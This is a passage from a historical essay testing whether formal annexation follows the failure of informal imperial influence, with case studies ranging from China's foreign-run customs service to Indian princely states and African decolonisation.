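This transfer of power required no conquest and no change in China's legal status. When Chinese officials fled, the commissioners, who already had offices and staff in the ports, began to receive money that they had previously only calculated. Aglen later described the Customs as an *imperium in imperio*, a state within a state, that was "practically independent in matters of government finance" and depended in the last resort on the foreign powers.

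Those powers backed it with force in 1923, when the Nationalist leader Sun Yat-sen threatened to take customs revenue at Canton. Several countries sent gunboats, and the Customs carried on as before. Sun led a rival government, so the gunboats protected Beijing's share as well as the bondholders'. But Beijing could not use the revenue freely, since Aglen paid the foreign debts before Beijing received anything. During these years foreigners controlled an important part of Chinese public finance, even by a strict definition of informal control.

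### How China recovered the Customs

In January 1927, the Beijing government, which had little authority in the provinces, dismissed Aglen for refusing its order to collect an additional duty. He feared that enforcing the duty in Nationalist-controlled ports would split the service. A correspondent of The Spectator (1927) called his dismissal Beijing's "most definite break with the established order" so far. No foreign power sent ships to restore him. The month before his dismissal, Britain had announced that it was willing to revise its treaties with China.

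By 1929 the Nationalists had taken most of China and made Nanjing their capital. In agreements between 1928 and 1930, the powers gave up their control of Chinese tariffs, which had stood at about 5 per cent for decades, so the government could raise them. The Nationalists also chose a new Inspector General, Frederick Maze, over the British Foreign Office's candidate, Arthur Edwardes. Maze was Hart's nephew and had worked well with Nationalist officials in Shanghai. British diplomats pressed him to withdraw, but he refused. The Customs still had a British head, but he owed his post to the Chinese government. Maze promoted Chinese staff to senior positions and supplied Chiang Kai-shek's government with revenue it badly needed.

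Japan invaded in 1937, and Maze stayed in occupied Shanghai despite orders to move to Chongqing, the wartime capital. He wanted to keep the service intact and keep paying the bondholders. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Wang Jingwei's Japanese-sponsored government replaced him with Kishimoto Hirokichi, a Japanese customs official. Chiang's government then rebuilt its own Customs under an American, Lester Knox Little, with Ding Guitang as his deputy, so China had two services until 1945. Little followed the Nationalists to Taiwan in 1949 and resigned the next year, and Chinese officers succeeded him. Ding stayed on the mainland and worked for a time under the Communists.

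### Joint rule, informal empire or an arm of the state?

The American historian John Fairbank called the system "synarchy", meaning joint administration by Chinese and foreigners. He argued that the treaty ports continued a long tradition in which Chinese rulers gave powerful outsiders a place in government. The Qing emperors were themselves Manchus rather than Han Chinese. Synarchy describes Hart's first thirty years well, when the court gained reliable revenue and foreign merchants gained predictable duties. But the court had not chosen its partners freely, because British and French troops had fought their way into Beijing in 1860. Brunero points out that the term also fits the Republic badly, because Aglen no longer shared power with a government that could supervise him.

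Brunero regards the Customs as an imperial institution. Some of her evidence comes from Maze, who called it an "outpost of British Empire" and compared it to the Indian Civil Service. But Maze had a reason to emphasise how much he had done for Britain, because he felt that the Foreign Office had abandoned him. According to Horowitz, he also portrayed the Customs as a Chinese agency and Hart as a great friend of China, and he pruned his own archives to match. The gunboats of 1923 and the deposits in foreign banks are better evidence for informal empire because they do not depend on how Maze wanted people to see the Customs.

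Van de Ven places the Customs within the Chinese bureaucracy and argues that it helped to keep China together at critical moments. In 1937, while Maze was in London for the coronation of George VI, Kishimoto passed on orders from his Chinese superiors to staff, many of them Japanese, who were dealing with the Japanese invasion. This is striking evidence of loyalty to the service and is hard to explain if national interest always came first. Van de Ven's argument is less convincing for the warlord years because the Customs stayed united then partly to pay foreign creditors, though it could serve them and the Chinese state at the same time.

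The argument has also been political. Chang (2020), in *Sir Robert Hart and the Writing of Modern Chinese History*, traces a dispute over Hart's diaries between Chinese Communist and Western historians from about 1957 to 1995.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we ask who held each power at a given date. Chinese governments dismissed an Inspector General in 1863 and again in 1927. They could not set their own tariff from the 1840s until 1929, but treaties had taken that power from them before the Customs existed. They could use the revenue fairly freely until 1895, but very little of it after 1911. Foreign control of the money was at its strongest for only about fifteen of the roughly eighty years of British influence in the Customs.

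### Why did no power annex China?

Foreign powers did annex parts of China. Russia acquired about a million square kilometres in the north-east through treaties of 1858 and 1860, Britain took Hong Kong and Kowloon, and Japan took Taiwan in 1895. Germany, Russia, France and Britain leased Chinese ports in 1898, and many observers expected a partition like Africa's. But no foreign power annexed the central provinces, where most of the people and trade were.

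Rivalry between the powers best explains why none of them annexed China in the years around 1898. Japan had won the Liaodong peninsula, in southern Manchuria, in the war of 1894–95, but Russia, Germany and France made it give the territory back. Three years later Russia leased the tip of the peninsula. Any power that tried to take Beijing or the Yangtze valley could expect at least as much opposition. Britain had the largest trade, and if China had been partitioned it would have risked losing access to ports in other countries' shares. The United States had no sphere of influence in China, and in 1899 it asked the other powers to keep trade open to everyone.

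In China, several powers already had merchants, loans and legal rights in the same ports, and most-favoured-nation clauses in their treaties gave each of them any privilege that another obtained. A power that annexed a major port would have threatened all the others' rights, and it could not have conquered the country before they reacted. At Lagos, by contrast, rivalry had sped up annexation. Britain could take that small island before France responded, and France had little there to defend.

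Manchuria supports this explanation. Japan occupied it in 1931–32, when the Depression had made the other powers unwilling to intervene. When the new client state of Manzhouguo seized the customs houses there, Britain protested only hesitantly and unofficially. But even without intervention from its rivals, Japan chose a client state over annexation.

China also had a central government that could make agreements and keep them, at least until 1911. In 1900 the powers held Beijing and could have removed the dynasty that had supported the Boxers. Hart, who had just survived the siege of the legations, advised them to patch up Manchu rule rather than partition China, because he expected Chinese resistance to last for generations. His own job depended on a Chinese government, but the powers also needed one to pay the indemnity, and they did much as he suggested.

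If informal control needs a working central government, the foreign powers should have withdrawn or taken over after 1916, when Beijing lost control of most of the provinces. They did neither, partly because they were at war with each other until 1918, and partly because the Customs, the part of the government that mattered most to bondholders, still worked and could now pay foreign creditors by itself.

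Administrators would not have been the main expense of annexing China and ruling its some 400 million people. At the Indian Civil Service's ratio of about one member to 300,000 people, China would have needed roughly 1,300 senior officials. The Customs already employed 1,387 foreigners in 1907, though many of them only searched ships and examined cargo.

Conquering China would have taken much more money and many more soldiers than controlling its customs. European armies reached Beijing fairly easily in 1860 and 1900, but they did not try to hold the country. Japan tried after 1937, but in 1945 it still had about a million soldiers in China and had not made Chiang's government surrender, even though Chinese collaborators helped it govern the occupied areas.

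Annexation would also have added little to what Britain already had by treaty. British merchants paid low duties and lived under British law in the treaty ports, and British investors had made loans secured on customs revenue that a British official supervised. In the cost models' terms, informal control gave Britain most of the value of China for a small part of the cost of ruling it.

But these gains do not explain why Britain let so many of them go. Between 1927 and 1930 it lost the fixed tariff and its say over the Inspector General, and it did not use force to recover either. Gallagher and Robinson's phrase "trade with rule when necessary" would lead us to expect at least some pressure for rule. Horowitz thinks Britain no longer had the capacity or desire to use its power in Asia as it had before the First World War. Force had also become a poor way to protect trade, because gunboats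 could not make Chinese customers buy from British merchants. A strike and boycott in Canton and Hong Kong in 1925–26 had cost those merchants heavily.

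## Does formal takeover usually follow when indirect influence fails?

In the late 1920s Britain lost most of its control over China's customs and tariffs and did not try to annex territory to make up for it. A single case, whether this one or the annexation of Lagos, can't show what usually happens. For that, we have to compare places that dominant powers controlled through intermediaries and see whether annexation was more common where the arrangement had failed.

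The answer depends largely on how failure is defined. Here, a bargain has failed when the collaborator refuses to deliver what he used to, or no longer can. Rising demands alone do not count as failure, because any government that annexes a country wants more from it.

### Cases of each kind

| | Annexed | Not annexed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargain failed** | Punjab, 1849 | Afghanistan, 1842; Mexico, 1867; Egypt, 1882 (occupied); China's customs, 1927–30 |
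| **Bargain held** | Awadh, 1856; Lagos, 1861 (arguably); Hawaii, 1898 | Nepal after 1816; Hyderabad after 1800 |

The Punjab fits the pattern Gallagher and Robinson described. After defeating the Sikh kingdom in 1846, the East India Company left a child, Duleep Singh, on the throne and soon put a British Resident in charge of his council. In 1848 a rising at Multan spread to much of the Sikh army, and the next year the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed the kingdom. Even here, the young maharaja had not broken any promise himself, and some historians suspect Dalhousie of letting the revolt grow until he could justify conquest.

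In Afghanistan the Company suffered a much worse failure and left. It had invaded in 1839 because it feared Russian influence, and had replaced the ruler, Dost Muhammad, with Shah Shuja, a former king who had lived for years on a British pension. Shuja could not govern without British troops and money. In 1841 the British cut their payments to the Ghilzai chiefs, who kept the passes to India open, and the chiefs closed them. Kabul revolted in November. The garrison of about 4,500 soldiers retreated in January 1842 with some 12,000 camp followers, and nearly all of them died or were captured. Assassins killed Shuja in April.

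The British could still have taken the country. An army recaptured Kabul in September, destroyed the main bazaar and marched back to India within weeks. The new governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, was willing to annex territory elsewhere, and took Sind the following year. But occupying Afghanistan had cost more than a million pounds a year, far more than its taxes could bring in, and the Russian threat had receded after an expedition towards Khiva turned back in 1840. Dost Muhammad, whom Britain had gone to war to remove, recovered his throne. Britain eventually did fairly well out of his return, since he later accepted a British subsidy and stayed out of the Indian rebellion of 1857.

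France made a similar choice in Mexico, where it had put the Austrian archduke Maximilian on a throne in 1864. He failed to win the country over, the United States pressed the French to leave, and they did. Mexican republicans shot him in 1867.

Awadh, which British documents call Oudh, is the clearest annexation of a compliant ally. Under a treaty of 1801, its ruler gave the Company about half his territory. The treaty also required him to adopt policies "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects" (Iyer 2010, *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*). British officials complained for decades that his successors were governing badly, and one governor-general threatened to take over in 1831, so misrule does not explain why the Company annexed Awadh in 1856. Dalhousie's letters offer a better explanation. In 1848 he described Awadh and Hyderabad as "on the highroad to be taken under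 our management" (quoted in Iyer 2010). When the British Resident presented a treaty surrendering the government, King Wajid Ali Shah refused to sign but ordered his troops not to resist.

The king of Awadh was still delivering what the British had asked of him. A defender of the theory could reply that his other bargain, with his own subjects, had failed. This reply has some merit, because British protection had spared the dynasty the usual consequences of governing badly. But in 1857 the rebels of Awadh crowned the king's young son.

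Bargains that worked and stayed informal get the least attention. Nepal accepted a British Resident after losing a war in 1816, became a source of soldiers for the British, and sent troops to help them fight the rebels of 1857. Britain never annexed it. In India itself, local rulers still governed about 45 per cent of the land in 1911, although the British had had over a century of opportunities to annex it.

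Two places in the table are hard to classify. Britain occupied Egypt without taking sovereignty, so whether it counts as a takeover depends on whether we judge by law or by who held power. In Lagos, Dosunmu was obedient but could not give merchants the courts they wanted.

Annexation can happen without a failure of indirect influence, as in Awadh, and doesn't always follow one, as in Afghanistan. Formal takeover may still usually follow failure, so we also need to know how common such exceptions were.

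### Why annexation always seems to follow a crisis

Historians of an annexation normally work backwards from it. They nearly always find a crisis, because relations between an empire and a weaker ruler produced one every few years, over an unpaid debt, say, or a murdered trader. The same kinds of crisis occurred in places that kept their rulers, but fewer historians look for them there. The written record makes the problem worse, because a government that annexed a country had to justify itself. It collected reports of misrule and disorder, as the East India Company did for Awadh, but had no reason to do so for a ruler it meant to leave alone.

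We therefore learn little from the fact that most annexations followed a crisis. We need to know what share of crises led to annexation, and how that compares with the rate of annexation in quiet periods. We can calculate this from Iyer's data for one kind of crisis, the death of an Indian ruler without a natural heir.

| Period | States whose ruler died without a natural heir | States annexed for that reason |
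|---|---|---|
| 1819–1847 | 26 | 1 |
| 1848–1856 (Dalhousie) | 8 | 4 |
| 1857–1884 | 16 | 0 |

A historian who studied only the five annexations would find that a ruler had died without an heir before each one. A ruler also died without an heir in the other 45 cases, but the state survived, or at least Britain did not use the death as grounds for annexation.

British policy caused the difference between the rows. A ruler without a son could adopt an heir, and earlier governors-general had often recognised adoptions. In 1848 Dalhousie announced that he would not recognise them without a strong political reason, and that the territory would instead pass to the Company. Under this policy, the doctrine of lapse, he took Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. He also wanted the other four states, but the Company's directors overruled him on Karauli, and various obstacles kept him from taking the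 remaining three.

The doctrine of lapse took no account of whether a ruler had kept his agreements with the British. Jhansi's rulers had been loyal for decades, as Lakshmi Bai, the last raja's widow, pointed out in her petitions against the annexation. She later led troops against the British in the rebellion. During Dalhousie's term the Company annexed four of the eight states where a ruler died without an heir, but only three of the other 65. A ruler's death without an heir raised a state's risk of annexation from about 5 per cent to 50 per cent, even though it revealed nothing about the state's usefulness to the British.

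Iyer collected these cases for a different purpose, to measure the long-term effects of direct rule. Among districts still under Indian rulers in 1848, she used the heirless deaths as a natural experiment to separate the effect of British rule from whatever had attracted the British. By the 1980s and early 1990s, the districts that had come under direct rule had fewer villages with middle schools, health centres and good roads.

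Her findings on farming are more relevant to why the British annexed territory. In a simple comparison, formerly British districts have more irrigation and higher overall crop yields than formerly princely ones. In the natural experiment this advantage is no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the British had chosen better land to annex. The districts they annexed get about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year on average, compared with about 1,080 in the others. A government that depended on land revenue had a reason to annex good land even if its ruler behaved well.

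#### Replacing princes after 1858

After the rebellion, the British Crown took over from the Company and gave up annexing Indian states, partly because many princes had helped the British. But it kept the right to remove a ruler who governed badly. By 1947 it had deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's sample, usually replacing him with a relative. The charge of misrule seems to have had some basis, since districts in these states later had no significant advantage in public services over directly ruled districts, while districts in the other princely states did.

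This is strong evidence that a dominant power can tolerate repeated failures for a long time without taking over. It is weaker evidence about informal empire, because the princes were already under British authority.

### Bankers, bridgeheads and ministers

Broken bargains may not determine which places an empire annexed, and P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins looked for another explanation in the City of London. In *British Imperialism* (1993) they argued that the bankers, investors and landowners of southern England, whom they called gentlemanly capitalists, had the same schooling and outlook as the ministers who made policy. In their view, governments therefore cared more about debts and sound money than about markets for northern manufacturers.

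Hopkins had already made a version of this case for Egypt in a 1986 article on the invasion of 1882. Britain took about 80 per cent of Egypt's exports by 1880, and British investors held much of Egypt's debt. Hopkins argued that Egypt was not in anarchy before the British attacked and that Urabi's party did not threaten the canal. If he is right, the occupation largely caused the collapse that Gallagher and Robinson used to explain it, and British ministers ordered the invasion because a working Egyptian government wanted a say over a budget that paid foreign bondholders.

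This objection is serious because Egypt is the theory's main example, but the evidence about motives is less secure. Historians have found that Egyptian bonds made up more than a third of Gladstone's own investments in 1882, yet he was reluctant to intervene until that summer. London finance also had a lot at stake in Argentina, where Britain left the debt crisis of 1890 to a committee of bankers.

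Darwin, in *Imperialism and the Victorians* (1997), paid more attention to Britons overseas. He defined imperialism as a sustained effort to assimilate a region to another power's political, economic or cultural system, whether or not sovereignty changed hands. He explained the pattern of British annexations by "bridgeheads", the traders, settlers, missionaries or officials already established in a place, together with their connections at home. Since London had no settled plan, a strong bridgehead could draw the state in. Darwin's later chapter *Victorian origins* describes how these groups sought local land, revenue and manpower, and constantly lobbied the press and their allies in London. He considers Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who promoted British expansion in southern Africa, the supreme practitioner of this kind of politics.

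A bridgehead is most likely to bring about annexation when it is growing, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that takeover follows failure. The planters of Hawaii fit this idea, and so does the East India Company, an unusually large bridgehead with its own army. But the British merchants of Shanghai and Buenos Aires were also rich and well connected, and neither city became a British colony. Bridgeheads are better at explaining how demands for annexation reached London than why ministers agreed to them.

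#### Why Britain kept Uganda

The annexation of East Africa shows how much could depend on the minister. *The Scramble for East Africa*, by the historian Jonas Fossli Gjersø, begins with Zanzibar. Its sultan had been a British client since 1862, and his influence extended to the mainland coast. In 1884 German agents began to acquire territory inland. A commission of the European powers then recognised the sultan's rule only over some islands and a ten-mile coastal strip, and Britain and Germany divided the interior between them. Germany had destroyed most of the value of Britain's bargain with the sultan on the mainland, although he had not switched his allegiance to another power.

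Britain left its share of the interior to a private firm, the Imperial British East Africa Company, which made a treaty with Mwanga, the king of Buganda. Garrisoning Uganda cost the company £40,000 to £50,000 a year, and it ran short of money. In 1891 Lord Salisbury accepted its decision to leave. Missionary supporters helped pay for another year, but in May 1892 Salisbury accepted a second decision to leave.

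The Liberals won the election that summer, and their foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, was the only member of the cabinet who wanted to stay in Uganda. He feared that withdrawal would lead to a massacre of missionaries and their converts, and that the public would blame the government, as it had when General Gordon died at Khartoum in 1885. The cabinet agreed to a delay, and missionary and anti-slavery societies campaigned through the autumn. Uganda became a protectorate in 1894. The company's failure was the same in September 1892 as it had been in May, when Rosebery's predecessor was ready to abandon the country.

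Gjersø uses this episode against the argument in *Africa and the Victorians* that Britain took Uganda to protect Egypt. He doubts that Salisbury would have given up a vital position to save £40,000 a year, and points out that an 1892 War Office memorandum on British interests in Uganda never mentioned its importance to the Nile or Egypt. But in 1890 Salisbury had told his negotiator to claim "the whole of the Nile watershed", which is harder for Gjersø to explain. He reads the phrase as an opening bid and a convenient geographical label. Salisbury may also have wanted to keep other Europeans off the river without paying to occupy it himself.

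### Differences in power

David Landes, an American economic historian, thought that historians trying to explain when and where empires grew should study the distribution of power more than the incentives to use it. In *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (Landes 1981), he restated a model he had first proposed twenty years earlier. According to the model, wherever one society is much stronger than another, somebody will try to turn potential dominion into actual dominion and will find a justification, whether greedy or altruistic.

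The statistical evidence on which countries became colonies partly supports him. In *Who was colonized and when?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) tried to predict which non-European countries Western European powers colonised, and when. An earlier version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), covers 111 countries with about 95 per cent of the population outside Europe. The researchers measured how long agriculture and organised states had existed in each country, how much of the technology of 1500 it used, its distance from Europe, its latitude and its exposure to malaria. They then estimated one equation for whether it became a colony and another for the date.

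Countries with older states, older agriculture and more technology were less likely to be colonised, and those that were colonised tended to be colonised later. In the 2012 version, the factors together accounted for over half of the variation in whether a country became a colony and almost half of the variation in the date. Malaria delayed colonisation but had no clear effect on whether it happened.

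Ertan and colleagues think societies with established states and good technology were better able to defend themselves, a view close to Landes's. Robinson's theory could explain the same pattern, because such societies could also supply collaborators who kept their promises, so Europeans had less need to annex them. The data cannot separate the two explanations because they do not record whether Europeans had informal control beforehand. China, for example, counts as never colonised, regardless of any foreign control over its customs revenue.

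Landes's model is also more useful for explaining where empires could expand than what form they took. The East India Company was much stronger than Awadh both in 1801, when it settled for half the territory, and in 1856, when it took the rest.

In *Continuity or Change?* (2020), Carl Müller-Crepon studied the form colonial rule took once Britain and France held territory in Africa. He checked whether precolonial rulers' lines of succession survived, and used data on local treasuries to measure how much power British officials left to African authorities. French colonisation ended the ruling line in about seven out of ten precolonial states, roughly twice the share under British rule. In Dahomey, for example, the French put a new king on the throne in 1894 and deported him in 1900. In a summary of the same title from the African Economic History Network, he adds that the British ruled more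 indirectly where they found centralised states, while the French tended to rule such places more directly.

Two empires treated similar African states differently, so having a usable local ruler did not guarantee indirect rule. French administrators had a centralised model of government and were more willing to impose it. This is only indirect evidence for the central claim, because all of these places were already under formal rule. Ertan and colleagues also provide only indirect evidence, because they measured how developed a society was centuries earlier, not how well its bargain was working. Iyer's counts come closest to a test because they include both states that survived and states that did not, but she recorded deaths and depositions, which are imperfect signs of a broken bargain.

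### Venezuela in 2026

Analysts have described American dealings with Venezuela in terms of informal empire. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, and Donald Trump announced that the United States would "run Venezuela". According to Phenomenal World's *Bolivarian Twilight* (2026), Trump was already talking to cooperative authorities there. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Ahram Online's *Trump’s imperialism without alibis* describes an "informal receivership", in which the American government sells Venezuelan oil, holds the proceeds, and uses access to the money to discipline local officials. It identifies colonial indirect rule as the nearest precedent.

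Other writers make similar comparisons. An essay in The Nation (2026) draws a parallel with the British Empire's use of trade monopolies and administrative influence, and one in the Journal of Democracy describes an emerging American "tutelage". *Competing visions for Venezuela*, from the Brazilian institute CEBRI, refers to "protectorate-like" subordination. IPS Journal's *Adios sovereignty* argues that Venezuela is formally sovereign but that Washington has the final say on strategic decisions. Rodríguez told the public that an energy agreement of 28 August did not infringe Venezuela's sovereignty. These writers are mostly interpreting current events, and they use the language of empire more than they test a theory about it.

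If these accounts are accurate, the arrangement is informal control, not indirect rule. The United States removed a president who would not cooperate and then worked through his deputy. American control of the oil money resembles foreign control of China's customs revenue after 1911. *From Regime Change to Regime Management*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the United States will almost certainly have to use more force and will bear responsibility if violence escalates. Even if the arrangement fails, annexation is much less likely than it would have been in 1850, because international law now forbids it. A modern failure that ends in withdrawal or a new collaborator would therefore be weak evidence of what Victorian governments usually did.

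### How much failure explains

Formal takeover does not always follow when indirect influence fails, and it can happen without such a failure. Failure may still make takeover more likely, but there is too little evidence to estimate by how much. A proper test would start with a list of every society under informal control at a certain date, including the uneventful ones. Researchers would then record, for each year and without knowing what happened next, whether the collaborator was delivering what the imperial power wanted. They could then compare the rate of annexation after failures with the rate in other years.

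In these cases, failure seems only to force a government to make a decision it could otherwise put off. The decision itself depends on other things, such as whether a rival is ready to move in and whether the territory can pay for its own administration. In Uganda it also depended on who would be blamed for leaving. Ellenborough had little to fear on any of these counts in 1842, and he brought his army home from Kabul.

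## Did empires end because their collaborators withdrew?

When a bargain failed in Kabul in 1842, Britain left Afghanistan and kept the rest of its empire. Between 1945 and 1975 the European powers gave up nearly all their colonies, including many that had caused them little trouble. Robinson thought collaboration explained this too. In his 1972 essay he argued that colonial rulers chose or were forced to leave when they ran out of local collaborators, and that the timing depended largely on how soon nationalists could turn cooperation into refusal.

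A governor could "run out" of collaborators while some chiefs were still willing to help, because a loyal chief was of little use once his own people had stopped obeying him. Robinson's claim is more plausible if it covers such cases, but it is also harder to test, because historians have to judge how much of a following each chief or politician had.

### Why help became harder to find after 1940

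Before the war, colonial governors usually avoided any interference that might threaten local elites or provoke general discontent. *The Late Colonial State Revisited* (Darwin, 2025) describes this as a golden rule among them. After 1945 London ordered them to break it. Britain was short of dollars and wanted its colonies to produce more, so it sent agronomists, vets and other experts into the countryside and kept control of the prices farmers received for export crops. Historians call this the "second colonial occupation".

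Some chiefs had to enforce unpopular rules about land and livestock, which made them look like agents of the government. Others lost powers to new local councils, because officials now thought chiefs too conservative to carry out development. Farmers in different districts had previously quarrelled with their own chiefs, but now they had a common opponent in the capital. Nationalist politicians could unite them with trade unionists, traders and former soldiers.

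Gallagher had noticed a similar process in India between the wars. According to Hack's *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (2019), he argued that a more active empire needed more collaborators, but its activity made them harder to find and more expensive. Darwin adds that governors lost the freedom to make local deals because London increasingly decided which constitutions to offer and whom to conciliate.

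Bührer and colleagues argue that colonial states lost touch with their subjects much earlier, when they began to replace chiefs with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century. This change may have weakened colonial rule, but it was too slow to explain why so many colonies became independent within twenty years of each other.

### The Gold Coast, 1948–1957

The Gold Coast, now Ghana, was one of Britain's most prosperous African colonies, and officials thought it one of the most contented. Its 1946 constitution let councils of chiefs choose 13 of the legislature's 18 elected members.

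Farmers in the Gold Coast lived mainly from cocoa, and a virus called swollen shoot was killing their trees. Government scientists said the only remedy was to cut out the diseased trees, and the government adopted this policy. A state marketing board bought the crop and built up huge reserves that farmers' representatives could not control. Imported goods were scarce and expensive, and in January 1948 Africans began a boycott of European shops.

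On 28 February former soldiers marched through Accra to petition the governor. When they left the police-approved route and headed for his residence, the police opened fire at a crossroads and killed three of them. The boycott had just ended, and the shops' new prices, which took effect that day, disappointed people who had expected larger cuts. Riots and looting spread to other towns, and 29 people died. The governor asked for troops. According to Hansard (1948), they were battalions of the Nigeria Regiment, so he relied on Africans from one colony to restore order in another. He also detained six leaders of the United Gold Coast Convention, a party of lawyers and merchants. One of them was its secretary, Kwame Nkrumah.

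Three commissioners came from Britain to investigate. In *Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Disturbances*, Watson, Dalgleish and Murray (1948) blamed the cocoa policy, high prices, slow promotion of Africans and much else. They also thought the government had failed to notice that chiefs were losing authority. "Native authority in its widest sense is diminishing," they wrote, and observed that people in the Gold Coast knew about self-government in India, Burma and Ceylon.

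The commissioners described something close to Robinson's mechanism more than twenty years before he did. But a critic in The Spectator (1948) complained that they seemed to have heard the Convention's leaders and none of the chiefs on the Legislative Council, which may partly explain their low opinion of chiefs.

#### Choosing a new partner

British officials first hoped to share power with moderate politicians and chiefs. They appointed an all-African Committee on Constitutional Reform under a judge, Henley Coussey, and included the Convention's leading men but left out Nkrumah. He broke with the Convention in June 1949 and founded the Convention People's Party, which demanded immediate self-government. It recruited market women, trade unionists, farmers and young men with a few years of schooling, whom the lawyers who led the Convention had largely ignored. In January 1950 Nkrumah called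 a campaign of strikes and boycotts, and the government declared an emergency and imprisoned him.

Nkrumah was still in prison in February 1951, when his party won 34 of the 38 seats open to popular election. The governor, Sir Charles Arden-Clarke, could in theory have formed a government without him, because chiefs' councils had filled another 37 seats in the 84-seat assembly. Instead, Arden-Clarke released him within days and asked him to lead the government.

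Britain had therefore not run out of willing collaborators in the Gold Coast. The chiefs were still available, but the election had shown that they could not secure the country's cooperation. Nkrumah could, and for six years he governed alongside a British governor and British civil servants. The colony's reserves stayed in London, where they supported the pound. In return he expected full independence, which no earlier collaborator in the colony had been able to demand.

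Britain had a second chance to choose differently. In 1954 Nkrumah's government kept the price paid to cocoa farmers far below the world price. Farmers and chiefs in Ashanti, the old inland kingdom, formed the National Liberation Movement and demanded a federation, which would have slowed the transfer of power or broken it up. British ministers considered their case but insisted on another election in 1956. Nkrumah's party won more than two-thirds of the seats, and Ghana became independent on 6 March 1957.

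Robinson's theory explains fairly well why the British dropped the chiefs for Nkrumah, but it is less helpful on why they agreed to his demand for independence. In the 1920s officials would have waited for a politician who demanded less. Nkrumah could hold out for independence partly because India had already obtained it.

### India, 1935–1947

The British tried to win more collaborators in India between the wars. The Government of India Act of 1935 gave elected ministers control of the provinces, while the viceroy kept defence and foreign affairs. British officials hoped that provincial politics would absorb the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, and some of its leaders feared that it would. Darwin notes that Jawaharlal Nehru called the reforms a "charter for slavery" and failed to persuade his colleagues to boycott the elections of 1937. Congress politicians were soon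 running most provinces.

The Congress provincial ministries resigned in 1939, after the viceroy took India into the war without consulting them. In August 1942 Congress demanded that the British leave, and a widespread revolt followed its leaders' arrest. The most important collaborators of the 1930s had now withdrawn completely, but the police and army put down the revolt, and some 2.5 million Indians served in the forces during the war. So the withdrawal of one large group, even one with a mass following, was not enough to end British rule.

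By 1946 the British could no longer be sure of the Indian forces and police who had suppressed the Quit India movement in 1942. Thousands of Indian sailors mutinied in February, some police followed, and officials doubted that they could suppress another mass movement. These events fit Robinson's theory better if soldiers and police count as collaborators, and they should.

But Britain had already promised India self-government in 1942, when it needed Indian help against Japan. The war had also reversed the financial relationship. London had agreed to pay most of the additional costs of using the Indian army, and by 1945 it owed India more than £1,000 million. Hack reports Darwin's objection to Robinson that the growing demands of collaborators were more a consequence of British weakness than its cause. The timing of the 1942 promise supports Darwin, since it followed Britain's defeats in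 Asia. Indian politics may have mattered just as much, though, because a weaker Britain facing a divided or indifferent India might have stayed much longer.

### Louis and Robinson on the return to informal influence

The British did not expect independence to end their influence. They had already declared Egypt independent in 1922 while keeping troops in Cairo and control of the Suez Canal. As late as 1935, Darwin writes, the British High Commissioner told the Egyptian king that he would lose his throne if he appointed an unfriendly government, and the king accepted.

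Louis and Robinson argued in 1994 that Britain's withdrawal from formal empire after 1945 was partly an attempt to return to informal control, now with American support. Trade, aid and defence agreements with friendly successor governments would replace formal rule. After the war Britain could not pay for its world role, and the United States made up the difference with the loan of 1946, Marshall aid and military alliances. American governments disliked colonialism but disliked communism more, so they supported British power where it kept the Soviet Union out, and pressed Britain to come to terms with nationalists before communists could recruit them. Louis and Robinson thought that the empire had become an Anglo-American enterprise in which Britain was the junior partner.

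The Suez crisis of 1956 is their main evidence of who was in charge. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalised the canal company in July. Britain and France secretly arranged with Israel to attack Egypt and landed troops in November, without telling Washington. Investors sold sterling, and President Dwight Eisenhower's government refused to support the currency or let Britain draw on the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain lost about $280 million of its reserves in November alone. It accepted a ceasefire within two days of the landings and announced its withdrawal in early December. The Fund approved the money a week later, before the last British troops had left. Britain could not bear the penalty for continuing the war against American wishes, so on this one policy it was close to being under informal control.

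Louis and Robinson thought the partnership survived Suez. In their account, Britain went along with American plans afterwards, and both governments hurried to find moderate nationalists in Africa. Brock, in a thesis on the crisis, also finds that the Americans began the reconciliation.

Their argument works best for the Middle East and for the speed of British withdrawal from Africa after 1959. Suez cannot explain Indian independence or the decision to work with Nkrumah, because both came earlier. Informal influence also proved much weaker than the British had hoped. Until 1950 they tried without success to draw India into their defence planning. Ghana kept a British general in command of its army for a few years, but Nkrumah dismissed him in 1961 and sought help from the Soviet bloc. Hack notes that both Gallagher and Darwin thought Britain's economy too weak to hold its former colonies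 together.

### Costs, pressure, revolt and population

The main alternatives to Robinson's explanation are that colonies became too expensive, that international opinion turned against empire, and that armed revolts drove the colonial powers out. These causes overlap, since a revolt is expensive and attracts attention abroad. Any of them could also make collaborators change sides.

Grossman and Iyigun (1993), in *Population Increase, Extralegal Appropriation, and the End of Colonialism*, offer an economic explanation that does without collaborators altogether. In their model, colonial companies employ local families on a fixed amount of land. Each family divides its time between working for wages and stealing from the companies, and chooses whichever pays better. While the population is small, labour is scarce, wages are high and nobody steals. Population growth pushes wages down and profits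 up until theft pays as well as work. This happens when:

N / R = α / [(1 − α)φ]

Here N is the number of families, R the amount of land, α the share of output that goes to wages, and φ the effectiveness of time spent on theft. Beyond this point, all the additional labour goes into theft. Profits after theft fall steadily and reach zero when N / R = 1 / [(1 − α)φ].

A colony's profits disappear when its population reaches 1/α times the most profitable level, where α is the share of output that goes to wages. If wages take half of output, profits disappear by the time the population has doubled. The imperial power should leave before then, when profits no longer cover the expense of administration. Actual population growth was roughly large enough to fit this prediction, since Java's population rose by about 90 per cent between 1916 and 1960.

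A single large employer would pay enough to prevent theft, knowing that its own low wages would encourage it, whereas each of many small farmers would leave the problem to the others. Grossman and Iyigun use this difference to explain why Algeria, Kenya and Indochina had violent struggles while British West Africa and the Belgian Congo had few.

The model predicts the dates badly. Other things being equal, colonies with one or a few dominant employers should have stayed profitable for longer, yet the Gold Coast left the empire six years before Kenya. Its cocoa farmers also weren't employed by colonial companies, since most worked land that they or other Africans held.

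#### What evidence separates the explanations?

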